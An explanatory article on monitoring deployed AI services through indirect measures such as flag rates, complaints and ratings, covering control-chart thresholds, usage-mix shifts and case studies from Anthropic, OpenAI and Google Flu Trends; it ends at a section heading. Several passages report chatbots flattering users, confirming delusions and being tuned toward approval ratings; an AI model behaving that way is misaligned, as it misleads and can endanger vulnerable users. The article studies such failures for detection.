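# Detecting AI incidents from indirect measures when user behaviour shifts the baseline

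## How alerts are set from indirect measures

AI incident detection means noticing that an AI system already in use has begun to harm people, or harms them more often than it used to. The harm might be wrong medical advice, a leaked password or a chatbot that encourages a delusion. The companies that run such systems watch for these harms, as do outside regulators, journalists and researchers. Almost none of them can count the harm itself, so they measure something related to it, such as the share of conversations that an automatic filter marks as worrying or the number of complaints in a week. This substitute measure is called a *proxy indicator*. They estimate the indicator's level and spread when nothing is wrong (the *baseline*), then pick a value beyond which someone must investigate (the *alert threshold*).

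The method comes from the control chart, which Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories devised in the 1920s to separate ordinary variation in manufactured parts from variation with a cause worth finding. Public-health agencies later used similar charts to look for outbreaks of disease. A lathe makes the same bolt every day, but a chatbot gets new users, exam seasons and bad press, and each of these can move the indicator when the system hasn't changed. So an alert can go off when nothing has broken, and a real fault can go unnoticed because a change in user behaviour cancels its effect on the indicator.

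### Why harm is rarely observed directly

Some harm takes a long time to show. A bank that screens card payments learns which ones were fraudulent days or weeks later, when customers report charges they never made. A hospital that predicts a patient's risk may wait years for the outcome. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, uses the term "blind period" for the time between a decision and the arrival of its label, the record of what turned out to be true. For a chatbot, the label may never arrive, because someone who acts on bad advice and regrets it has no particular reason to go back to the conversation and say so.

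The volume of conversations is another obstacle. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to rate 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. The most common severe kind, in which the assistant confirms a delusion or makes things up, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. A human reviewer would have to read about 1,300 conversations, on average, to find one. A service with 100 million conversations a day, the paper's illustrative figure, would have about 76,000 such conversations each day.

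Privacy protections further limit what can be measured. Sharma and colleagues used a tool that shows analysts summaries of groups of conversations instead of the raw text. They could rate only single transcripts, so they did not measure dependence that builds up over, for example, three months of chats. Skumanich and Kim (2026) accept such limits as design requirements in *Post-Deployment Observability as a Foundation for Well-Being-Aligned Human–AI Co-Evolution*. Their proposed monitoring scheme does not track individuals across sessions and compares only aggregate signals with baseline expectations and thresholds.

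Ordinary software monitoring can miss AI incidents because it looks for crashes and slow responses. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* that a machine-learning system can stay available and return technically valid responses while its fairness, relevance or safety gets worse. Tracking how often the system is wrong requires labels. When operators have none, they use substitutes such as the model's own uncertainty or the output of an auxiliary model, according to the review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025).

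### Proxy indicators and what they miss

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a plan for responding to incidents with advanced AI models, lists several signals that a developer could monitor after release: automated checks on the model's inputs and outputs, user reports, news stories and public incident databases. Skumanich and Kim add sudden jumps in the volume of output. Each of these signals misses certain kinds of incident.

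| Proxy indicator | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | Conversations that an automatic classifier marks | Kinds of harm that the classifier does not recognise |
| User ratings | Thumbs up and thumbs down | Harm that users like or do not notice |
| Complaints | Messages to the operator | People who never complain |
| Refusal rate | Requests that the system declines | Harmful requests that it answers |
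| Volume anomalies | Sudden jumps in use or output | Harm at a steady volume |
| Input drift | Changes in what users send | Faults that appear with the same inputs |
| Model uncertainty | The system's own confidence scores | Confident mistakes |
| Press and incident databases | Events that become public | Events that nobody publishes |

User ratings can be higher for worse conversations. Sharma and colleagues found that, in feedback Claude users chose to submit, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got thumbs-up ratings more often than average. An operator who monitored only approval ratings could mistake a rise in such conversations for an improvement.

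Confidence-based performance estimation, a popular technique based on model uncertainty, uses a model's predicted probabilities to estimate how often the model is right. This works while the model is well calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The method is least reliable after a change in the world, which is when the operator most needs it. Solozobov notes that such a change tends to ruin calibration, and that the estimate then usually comes out too favourable.

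Flag rates are the main indirect measure for AI services, but they are less reliable when the flagged behaviour is rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking. The company warns that at such low rates, small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers considerably. It compares this to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may pick out more healthy people than sick ones.

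Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 90% of the harmful ones but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 conversations, it flags 9 harmful ones and about 100 harmless ones. If the harm doubles, the total rises from 109 to 118, which is within the usual daily variation of about 10. If the harm stays the same but the classifier wrongly flags 0.12% of harmless conversations instead of 0.1%, the total rises to 129, about twice the increase caused by doubling the harm.

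### From a baseline to a threshold

The usual recipe takes five steps. Imagine a service with 100,000 conversations a day and a classifier that flags some of them.

1. Choose a baseline window, a stretch of time in which the operator believes nothing was wrong. Take 28 days, or 2.8 million conversations, of which the classifier flagged 10,640.
2. Compute the expected value. Here it is 10,640 divided by 2.8 million, or 0.38%, which means 380 flags on an ordinary day.
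3. Compute the spread. If every conversation has the same independent chance *p* of a flag and there are *n* conversations a day, the standard deviation of the daily share is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* = 0.0038 and *n* = 100,000 this comes to about 0.0195 percentage points, or between 19 and 20 flags.
4. Put the threshold three standard deviations above the expected value: 0.38% + 0.058% ≈ 0.44%, or about 438 flags.
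5. Compare each new day's share with the threshold, and investigate when it is higher.

A full control chart also has a lower limit, here about 0.32%, since an unexplained fall may mean that the classifier has stopped working.

Each step rests on an assumption that can fail. The baseline window may contain an undiscovered fault, which the chart then treats as normal. A short window gives an imprecise expected value, but a long one includes periods when people used the service differently. The formula in the third step allows only for chance, but real traffic also changes on weekends, and a single distressed user can produce a dozen flagged conversations in an evening. These effects make the true spread wider than the formula's, so a threshold based on the formula triggers alerts too often. Operators can instead calculate the spread from the observed daily values, but this gives a looser threshold.

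Alert limits are also harder to set for very rare events. Lecture notes on quality control from Auburn University state that the standard false-alarm rate for three-standard-deviation limits holds when the data roughly follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. Daily counts of 380 meet this condition, but an indicator that averages two events a day does not. For that indicator, an upper limit set by the same rule will produce false alerts more than three times as often as the normal curve predicts.

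### False alarms against delay

Two numbers measure how well a threshold works. The *false-alarm rate* is how often alerts occur when the system has not got worse, and the *detection delay* is the time between the start of a fault and the first alert. *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC*, a text on statistical process control (the modern name for Shewhart's method), gives the standard false-alarm rate for limits set three standard deviations either side of the expected value. If the process is stable and the data are normally distributed, 0.27% of points fall outside these limits, which is one false alarm every 370 points on average. With one point a day, that is about one a year. An operator who uses only the upper limit gets half as many false alarms.

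Moving the threshold improves one number and worsens the other. The table applies the normal approximation to the service above, whose usual rate is 0.38%, and counts only alerts at the upper limit.

| Upper threshold | Days between false alarms | Days to an alert if a fault lifts the share to 0.40% | To 0.42% | To 0.46% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations (0.42%) | about 44 | about 6 | about 2 | about 1 |
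| 3 standard deviations (0.44%) | about 740 | about 37 | about 5 | about 1 |

A large fault trips either threshold within a day or so, but the stricter one takes a month longer to detect a small fault. The customary limit is three standard deviations, though a lecturer on MIT OpenCourseWare stresses that there is nothing special about that number. He or she suggests that if false alarms cost a lot and a missed defect costs little, an engineer might want to respond a tenth as often, which puts the limits at roughly 3.6 standard deviations. Lower limits would suit a chatbot that may be encouraging suicide, because missing an incident would be far worse than investigating a false alarm.

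False alarms also add up across indicators. An operator who charts 100 indicators daily with limits on both sides should expect a false alert about every four days. O'Brien and colleagues ask developers to design thresholds with "alert fatigue" in mind, where staff have seen so many false alerts that they stop checking them properly.

All of these figures describe chance variation around a fixed baseline. They give no protection when the baseline itself moves.

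### Three factors behind every count

Complaints, incident reports and entries in public databases are counts of events that somebody noticed and recorded. One identity governs them:

**expected recorded events = exposure × harm rate × reporting propensity**

*Exposure* is the amount of use in which harm could occur, measured in conversations, users or (for a self-driving car) miles. The *harm rate*, which the watcher wants to know, is the number of harmful events per unit of exposure. *Reporting propensity* is the probability that someone notices and records a harmful event.

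Suppose a service handles a million conversations in a month, one in 10,000 does harm, and users report a tenth of the harmful ones. That makes 100 harmful conversations and 10 reports. The next month, an update doubles the harm rate, and the operator moves the report button into a submenu, which halves the share of harmful conversations that users report. There are now 200 harmful conversations, users report a twentieth of them, and the operator again receives 10 reports.

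An operator usually knows the exposure, but not the incident rate or the share of incidents that users report. Complaint counts can only be used to estimate the product of these two rates, and a longer series of counts only makes that estimate more precise. To separate them, someone has to measure one of the two independently, for instance by checking a random sample of conversations whether or not anyone complained.

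The same change in an indirect measure can have several causes, as OpenAI's reports of child sexual abuse material show. American companies that find such material on their platforms report it to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). OpenAI counted 75,027 of these reports from its services in the first half of 2025, and its *Trust & transparency* page gives 126,597 for the first half of 2026, an increase of 69%. If nothing else changed, 69% growth in use could explain the increase, and so could a 69% rise in abuse per user with flat use. The abuse rate could even have halved at constant use if detection became a little over three times as thorough. The number of reports also differs from the number of events because, according to the 2025 document, several reports may concern the same user or image, and follow-up reports count too.

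NCMEC's totals have shifted with changes in how readily companies report. It received more than 3,000 reports of sadistic online exploitation in 2025, over 125% more than the year before, and attributes the rise largely to better reporting by companies. Reports of child sex trafficking rose by 323% over the same year, and NCMEC points to the REPORT Act, a US law that required platforms to report such cases for the first time. If reports were treated as a measure of harm, the 323% rise would mean that trafficking had more than quadrupled. These explanations are NCMEC's judgement, which it is well placed to make because it receives the reports, but it cannot count the cases that nobody reported in earlier years.

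### A flag rate with two kinds of conversation

A classifier that scans every conversation does not depend on user complaints, and dividing the number of flags by the number of conversations adjusts for how much the system is used. The share of flagged conversations can still be misleading because it averages very different uses.

The example service handles two kinds of conversation. Ordinary conversations make up 90% of traffic, and the classifier flags 0.2% of them. Emotional conversations, such as those about loneliness or a break-up, make up the other 10%, and the classifier flags 2% of them. The overall flagged share is 0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.38%, which is the baseline used earlier, with an alert threshold of about 0.44%.

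Suppose the *usage mix*, meaning the shares of different kinds of user or task in the total, then changes. After a holiday, emotional conversations rise to 20% of traffic, while the system handles each kind of conversation as well as before. The overall share becomes 0.8 × 0.2% + 0.2 × 2% = 0.56%, more than nine standard deviations above the expected value. The alert fires, but it is a false alarm about the system, which has not got worse. More people in distress may be reason enough to act, but engineers won't find a broken update behind the rise. Even without so large a shift, the average day lies above the threshold once emotional conversations pass about 13% of traffic.

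A change in use can also hide a fault. Suppose emotional use falls to 5% while a faulty update raises the flag rate for emotional conversations from 2% to 3.8%. The overall flagged share is then 0.95 × 0.2% + 0.05 × 3.8% = 0.38%, the same as the baseline, so no alert fires even though the flag rate for emotional conversations has nearly doubled. Without the fault, the fall in emotional use would have lowered the share to 0.29%, below the lower limit, and triggered a false alert.

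Shifts in the usage mix are more likely to cause false alerts on a service with more traffic, because chance variation shrinks as traffic grows and the threshold drops with it. At 10,000 conversations a day, the threshold is about 0.56%, and the doubling of emotional use would cross it only about half the time. At a million a day, the threshold is just under 0.40%, and a rise in emotional use from 10% to just over 11% is enough to cross it. Shifts in the usage mix do not shrink as a service grows, so they cause most of the false alerts on a very large service.

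The flag rates in this example are invented, but gaps that wide exist. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for distortion in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software development. Software development made up about 40% of all use. If the operator can tell the groups apart, it can remove this particular error by reweighting them to a fixed mix.

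### What else moves an indicator

An indicator can move for five broad reasons. The table gives the direction in which each would push three measures on the same service.

| What changed | Example | Number of flags | Share flagged | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system | An update gives worse replies to distressed users | Up | Up | Probably up |
| The usage mix | More people bring personal troubles | Up | Up | Probably up |
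| The volume | Twice as many users with the same habits | Doubles | Level | Doubles |
| Reporting | A news story prompts people to complain | Level | Level | Up |
| The measuring classifier | A new version counts milder language | Up | Up | Level |

Changes in volume are easy to account for if the watcher knows the exposure, which outsiders often do not. Changes in the classifier are easy to overlook because the operator makes them to improve the measurement. In the example above, a new version that flags 0.27% of ordinary conversations instead of 0.2% would be enough to push the overall share over the threshold. OpenAI says that its later mental-health measurements may not be directly comparable with earlier ones because its definitions and tools keep changing. Running the new classifier on a stored sample of old conversations shows how much of a jump comes from the classifier. Changes in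 the system and changes in the usage mix are hard to tell apart because either can move all three measures in the same way.

Machine-learning researchers have terms for some of this. In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, while the relation between inputs and correct outcomes, P(Y|X), stays the same. In *concept shift*, that relation changes. The growth of emotional use is covariate shift, because people bring different problems but a good answer to each problem is still the same. Concept shift occurs when, for example, a regulator withdraws a medicine and the chatbot's usual answer about the dose becomes dangerous. Solozobov also lists prior probability shift, a change in how common an outcome is overall, such as a wave of fraud. A faulty update is none of these, because the system's answers get worse while the questions and their correct answers stay the same.

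Solozobov tested what proxies can detect without labels. He took about 590,000 transactions from a public fraud dataset, introduced artificial shifts, and hid the true outcomes for periods of 30 to 180 days. A combination of proxies detected covariate shift in every window, but never detected concept shift when the distribution of inputs stayed the same. The perfect result for covariate shift is partly due to his having created the shifts himself. The failure on concept shift is a more reliable finding, because a monitor that uses only the inputs and the model's scores for them can't detect a change that affects neither. Fraudsters exploit this by designing new schemes to look like ordinary purchases. False alarms are also common, because many shifts in the inputs do no damage, so a drift alarm is a poor indicator of harm.

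In practice several of these changes arrive together. A *concurrent shock* is an outside event, such as a news story or a pandemic, that moves the indicator during the period under watch. A widely read article about a chatbot and a suicide can bring in more distressed users, raise the total number of users and prompt complaints about conversations from months ago, all in the week when the operator releases a new model. One defence is a *comparator series*, a second series that should respond to the same outside events but not to the suspected fault. This might be complaints about a rival's chatbot. If both series jump in the same week, the article is the likelier cause. If only the operator's does, the new model becomes more suspect. The comparison assumes that the shock affects both series about equally, which is probably untrue of an article that names one company.

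## Operators' reports from live AI services

A company that runs an AI service knows details that outsiders don't, such as the hour an update went live and the share of traffic it reached. Companies sometimes publish these details in a post-mortem, an account of what went wrong and why staff didn't notice sooner. Post-mortems can show in detail how an indirect measure failed, but not how often such measures fail, because companies choose which incidents to write up and can't write up faults they never noticed. Two post-mortems from Anthropic, for example, began with complaints from users. Faults that users enjoy or can't see are probably underrepresented in these accounts.

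### Three faults that looked like ordinary complaints

In early August 2025, some users of Claude began to complain that its answers had got worse. Anthropic writes in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) that it found these early complaints hard to tell from the normal variation in user feedback. The complaints continued and had become more frequent by late August, so the company opened an investigation. It found three separate faults, all in the infrastructure that runs the models.

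| Fault | Began | What happened | Known extent | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | Some short requests went to servers meant for very long ones | 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, 16% in the worst hour | 4 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | Some requests to Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 | 2 September |
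| Sampling bug | 25–26 August | The system sometimes dropped the likeliest next word | Haiku 3.5, possibly also Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

The routing error stayed small for more than three weeks. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, and this sent many more requests to the wrong place. Complaints spiked the same day, but staff didn't immediately connect them to the change because it looked ordinary.

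A fault that affects 0.8% of requests barely changes the number of complaints. Suppose users complain about 2% of normal answers and 20% of misrouted ones. The overall complaint rate rises from 2% to 2.14% if 0.8% of requests are misrouted, and to 4.9% if 16% are. These complaint rates are invented, since Anthropic didn't publish its usual level of complaints or how much it varies. Outsiders therefore can't work out what threshold would have caught the fault in its first week. The investigation began about three weeks after the fault appeared. The fix came 30 days after the fault appeared and took another two weeks to reach every platform.

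The fault's measured size also depends on whether one counts requests or users. In the worst hour, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers, but about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message misrouted. Programmers send many requests, so a rare fault reaches a lot of them. If each request has an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sends 44 requests has a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted (1 − 0.992⁴⁴ ≈ 0.30). The chances weren't independent, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the message before. Some users could therefore get one bad answer after another, which an average over all requests doesn't show.

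Anthropic's notices during the incident used the smaller-sounding measure. On 9 September, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) quoted the company's statement that the fault had degraded "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests and that the effect had increased from 29 August. The post-mortem gave the figures of 16% and 30% eight days later. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company was still adding to its list of affected models on 12 September, more than two weeks after the sampling bug began.

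Besides receiving complaints, Anthropic ran benchmarks, tried changes on small groups first and had engineers test the model by hand. The benchmarks didn't show the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited what engineers could read, especially when a user hadn't submitted the conversation as feedback. The three faults produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints together looked like random deterioration.

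Anthropic also sells Claude through Amazon's cloud service, where misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and Google's, where it stayed below 0.0004%. Complaints from those customers might have served as a comparator series, but no one charted them by platform. If users everywhere had simply become harder to please, complaints should have risen on all three platforms. The comparison would have been imperfect, because many people who use Claude through another company's product would complain to that company first.

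The sampling bug's history goes back to December 2024, when engineers noticed that the system occasionally dropped the most probable next token (a word or part of a word) and added a workaround. They removed the workaround in August 2025, believing they had fixed the underlying cause, but this exposed a deeper bug that the workaround had been hiding. The bug came and went depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. Engineers never reproduced it on Sonnet 4, but they withdrew the change there as a precaution. It is still unknown whether the bug harmed any Sonnet 4 users.

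After the incident, Anthropic developed evaluations that distinguish working versions from broken ones more reliably, and said it would run quality checks continuously on the live service. It also added a test for unexpected characters and promised better tools for investigating complaints without exposing private conversations. It asked users to keep reporting problems, since their reports had helped to isolate the faults.

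Approval ratings would probably not have given an earlier warning. Sharma and colleagues list the monthly share of thumbs-up in feedback from Claude.ai users, based on about 43,000 ratings a month. It was 83.7% in July 2025, 83.5% in August, 81.2% in September and 83.7% in October. Chance would typically move the share by about a quarter of a point from month to month, so it could explain the fall in August. The 2.3-point fall in September is far too large for chance, but it came in a month when engineers had already fixed most of the trouble. The share had also fallen by 2.3 points between October and November 2024, and risen by 4.3 points between December and January.

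More than half of the thirteen month-to-month changes in that table are over three times what chance would typically produce. A control chart that allowed only for chance would have raised alerts in most months, often because ratings had improved. An operator who widened the limits to prevent these alerts would have missed the September fall too. The ratings come from the Claude.ai app, so they couldn't have shown problems in Claude Code.

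### Claude Code in 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published seven months after the first post-mortem, traces a new wave of complaints to three separate changes in Claude Code and two related products. The company had fixed all three by 20 April 2026. The models and the servers behind them were working normally. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), each change affected different traffic at different times, so users described very different symptoms depending on when they used the tool and which features they used.

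Willison (2026) quotes the details of one fault. On 26 March, Anthropic released a change that cleared Claude's older reasoning from any session that had been idle for more than an hour, so that the session would resume faster. The tool should have done this once, but a bug made it do so at every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The fault lasted for up to 25 days.

This fault depended on how people worked. It appeared only when a programmer left a task for an hour or more, such as for lunch, and then came back to it. An automated test that runs without such a break can't trigger it. The continuous checks that Anthropic had promised in 2025 might also have missed it if they examined only the model's answers, because the fault was in the software around the model.

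Accounts seem to differ on when the trouble started. Anthropic describes investigating reports for a month, InfoQ counts six weeks of complaints, and Willison refers to two months. Some users always complain about a tool this widely used, so the start of an incident is hard to date from complaints alone. This also makes the detection delay uncertain, even after the operator has found the cause.

### An update that users liked in tests

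On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update that made GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company had expected the update to be an improvement.

Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use stored test questions, generally looked good. Its A/B tests, in which a small number of users get the new version while the rest keep the old one, suggested that people liked the update. These tests compare thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. But some of the expert testers who spent time talking to the model thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, and it went ahead because of the positive signals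 from users.

This failure came from the outcome that the A/B test measured. People often like agreeable answers, so an update that makes a model more agreeable can raise its approval rating while making it worse. Testing ten times as many users would have shown the same preference with more confidence. A shift in user behaviour doesn't explain the failure, because both groups in an A/B test use the service at the same time.

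OpenAI had also trained the update on similar ratings, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. In reinforcement learning, a developer scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to give more answers like the high-scoring ones. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on the ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main score that had kept sycophancy in check, though it calls this an early assessment. Training on ratings pushes a model towards whatever earns approval, so good ratings afterwards are weak evidence that the model has improved. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target.

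Ratings reflect some harm once the user has recognised it. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude users gave a thumbs-up less often than average to conversations in which they appeared to have acted against their own values on Claude's advice, and they often expressed regret in these conversations. But when users appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, they rated the conversation more highly than average. An operator relying on ratings would therefore get the least warning about the most thoroughly misled users.

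OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April and watched early use and feedback over the weekend. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The first remedy came about three days after the release began, compared with about a month for Anthropic's routing error. OpenAI was probably faster because its fault reached the whole service within two days and affected the tone of ordinary conversations, whereas Anthropic's at first affected fewer than one request in a hundred. Counting from the testers' doubts before the launch, OpenAI took longer than three days.

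A change in how people used ChatGPT had also made the fault more dangerous. OpenAI says that people were asking for deeply personal advice more than they had even a year earlier. Flattery about a decision to stop taking medication could kill someone, a far greater harm than the nuisance of flattery about a line of code. The same rate of sycophantic answers can therefore do more harm as people's questions change, and a chart of that rate alone would not show the increase.

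In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI says it focused too much on short-term feedback and plans to give long-term satisfaction more weight. In a later post, it says that it will add sycophancy tests to its deployment process and that behaviour problems can now block a launch even when A/B tests look good. OpenAI also planned an optional early testing phase and said it would announce even subtle updates. Such announcements can affect monitoring, since users who know that a model has changed may look harder for faults and report more of them.

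Neither post gives a number for any of the indicators. OpenAI didn't publish the size of the A/B tests, the change in the thumbs-up rate or the level of complaints that led to its decision on Sunday. Readers therefore can't check its claim that the signals before launch were positive.

### Measuring rare conversations

OpenAI's October 2025 figures on sensitive conversations are not tied to a particular incident. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations containing explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap, so adding the percentages would count some people twice.

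These figures could become a baseline, but chance variation would be a poor guide for setting a threshold around them. Sharma and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users. At 800 million, 0.15% is 1.2 million people. If OpenAI checked every user and each had the same independent chance of a flag, the standard deviation would be about 1,100 people, and a three-standard-deviation threshold would be only about 3,300 people, or 0.3%, above the usual count. An exam season or a slightly different definition of "explicit" could easily change the count by more than that.

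OpenAI warns that changes in its users' behaviour may change the estimates substantially. It also describes a trade-off between precision (the share of flagged conversations that are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe conversations that are flagged), and it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the unsafe conversations. Outsiders have nonetheless used the 0.15% figure to estimate harm across a whole country.

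Changes to classifier settings can also shift an indirect measure. In another post about people in crisis, OpenAI says that its systems sometimes failed to block content because a classifier underestimated the content's severity, and that it was adjusting the thresholds. If a company lowers such a threshold, its systems block more answers, and anyone who uses the number of blocked answers as a harm indicator would conclude that harm had increased when protection had improved.

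The October post also reports that an updated GPT-5 gave far fewer answers that fell short of OpenAI's standards. OpenAI measured the improvement in three ways, and the table converts its test scores into failure rates.

| Kind of conversation | Fall in failures in live traffic | Failure rate on automated tests, before and after | Fall in failures as clinicians judged them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 65% | 73% → 8% | 39% |
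| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 23% → 9% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 50% → 3% | 42% |

All the results show an improvement, but its size varies a lot. For emotional reliance, failures fell by 94% on the automated tests and by 42% in the clinicians' judgement. Part of this gap arises because the clinicians compared the update with GPT-4o, while the other two columns compare it with an earlier GPT-5. The clinicians also agreed with each other about an answer only 71% to 77% of the time, when two people guessing at random between two options would agree half the time.

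The automated tests give both models the same difficult conversations, so a change in what users talk about can't affect the result. In live traffic, the failure rate would fall without any improvement in the model if users brought easier problems in October than in August. The test error rates, however, don't represent normal use, as OpenAI warns, because it chose conversations on which models tend to fail. An operator needs both measures, and a disagreement between them would be a reason to check whether use has changed. OpenAI has since added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental-health emergencies to its standard safety tests for future models.

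### A rising trend with several possible causes

Sharma and colleagues also tried to measure a change over time, in a study accepted as a poster at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Their main sample covers one week in December 2025, and Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude conversations only for a limited period, so they had no earlier sample of normal traffic as a baseline. Anthropic keeps conversations longer when users rate them with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so the researchers classified 563,612 of these from October 2024 to November 2025.

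People rate conversations that strike them as unusually good or bad, so rated conversations are not representative of ordinary traffic. In November 2025, about 5% of the rated conversations had mild potential to distort the user's beliefs. In the December sample of ordinary traffic, the figure was about 1.7%, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. The paper warns against comparing absolute rates between the two samples. A trend within the rated conversations can still be informative if the people who rate and their reasons for rating stay roughly the same.

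The researchers found that the share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the year, most sharply from about June 2025. They applied the same classifier to every month, so a change in the classifier can't explain the rise. They then considered several other causes.

One possible explanation was a change in the usage mix. The six riskiest topics, which include mental health and personal relationships, made up a growing share of the ratings. But the rate of potential distortion also rose within those topics, so the shift between topics can't explain the whole increase. This check doesn't rule out changes within a topic. If people who once asked for help with a birthday message now ask whether to leave a violent partner, both conversations still count as personal relationships.

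The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues doubt that the new models fully explain it, because the rate climbed over several months instead of jumping at the release. That argument would be weaker if users switched to the new models gradually, since the effects of a fault in the models would then also appear gradually. Charting the rate for each model version could help separate the models' effect from other causes, but some doubt would remain because users choose which model they use.

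The people giving feedback may also have changed. As Claude got better at basic tasks, users may have had fewer failures to report, leaving a larger share of personal conversations in the feedback. The monthly ratings allow a rough check. The thumbs-up share rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later. If the only cause was the loss of some thumbs-down ratings, none of them for distorting conversations, the share of distorting conversations would have risen by about 11%, for example from 4.0% to 4.4%. Most of the improvement in ratings also came before May 2025, whereas the sharp rise in distortion came afterwards. Fewer reports of failures therefore probably explain little of the rise, unless users also stopped giving a thumbs-up to routine successes, which is impossible to tell from the ratings.

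Users may have become more willing to talk about their troubles. Signs of vulnerability, such as an acute crisis or isolation, rose more than any other risk factor the study tracked, and moderate vulnerability appeared in about 4% of rated conversations by November 2025. The researchers think it unlikely that people's lives became so much harder within a year. But they can't tell whether the same users disclosed more or whether the people leaving ratings were more vulnerable than before.

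They also found that the rate of potential distortion in mental health conversations tended to be higher in months when the topic was more popular, with a correlation of 0.92. This may mean that users are drawn to such conversations, but the evidence is weak because any two quantities that both rise over 14 months will correlate strongly, whatever the reason.

Anthropic writes in its summary that it "can't pinpoint why" the rate increased. It adds that sycophantic behaviour has been declining across generations of Claude models, although sycophantic agreement is the most common way Claude distorts beliefs in the study. Both trends could be real if users increasingly brought problems on which even a less sycophantic model sometimes fails. The paper appeared in January 2026, about seven months after the sharp rise began, and recommends real-time monitoring and randomised trials for future work.

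## Flu searches and sepsis alerts checked against real cases

Anthropic and OpenAI had no independent count of harm to compare with their indicators, but public health researchers sometimes have one. American doctors report flu-like illness every week, so researchers could later check an algorithm that estimated flu from Google searches. Hospital records also help explain a jump in automated warnings of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. However, the main study of that jump counted patients rather than sepsis cases, so it provides weaker evidence than the flu data.

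### How Google Flu Trends worked

Google launched Flu Trends in November 2008. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the share of doctor visits that involve influenza-like illness, with a delay of one to two weeks. Flu Trends used Google searches to estimate the same share with a delay of about a day. Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues built it and describe their method in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (2009).

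1. They counted 50 million of the most common US search queries, week by week, and divided each count by all searches in the same place and week.
2. They tested each query on its own against the CDC's figures for nine regions, with 128 weeks of data per region.
3. They ranked the queries by fit and added up the best ones. The top 45 together gave the best match to data held back from the fitting.
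4. They fitted one equation to all 1,152 points (128 weeks × 9 regions): logit(*P*) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(*Q*) + ε.

*P* is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, *Q* is the share of searches that use the 45 queries, and ε is the error. The logit of a share *x* is the natural logarithm of *x*/(1 − *x*). Because *Q* is a share, growth in Google's traffic alone could not raise the estimate. But the constants β₀ and β₁ were fixed, so the estimates would stay accurate only if a given amount of illness always went with the same share of searches.

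At first the estimates matched the CDC's figures well, with an average correlation of 0.97 over 42 later weeks in each region. But some of the top 100 queries were unrelated to flu. "High school basketball" was among them because the basketball season coincides with the flu season, and the fit dropped steeply once the researchers added query 81, "oscar nominations". They left both out, but a search through 50 million candidates can also turn up queries that look related to flu and match only by coincidence. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) calls the first version "part flu detector, part winter detector".

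Ginsberg and colleagues warned that searches by worried healthy people, or a recall of a popular cold remedy, could cause a false alert. They fitted the model only to weeks in the flu season because the CDC gave no figures for the rest of the year.

### The missed wave of 2009

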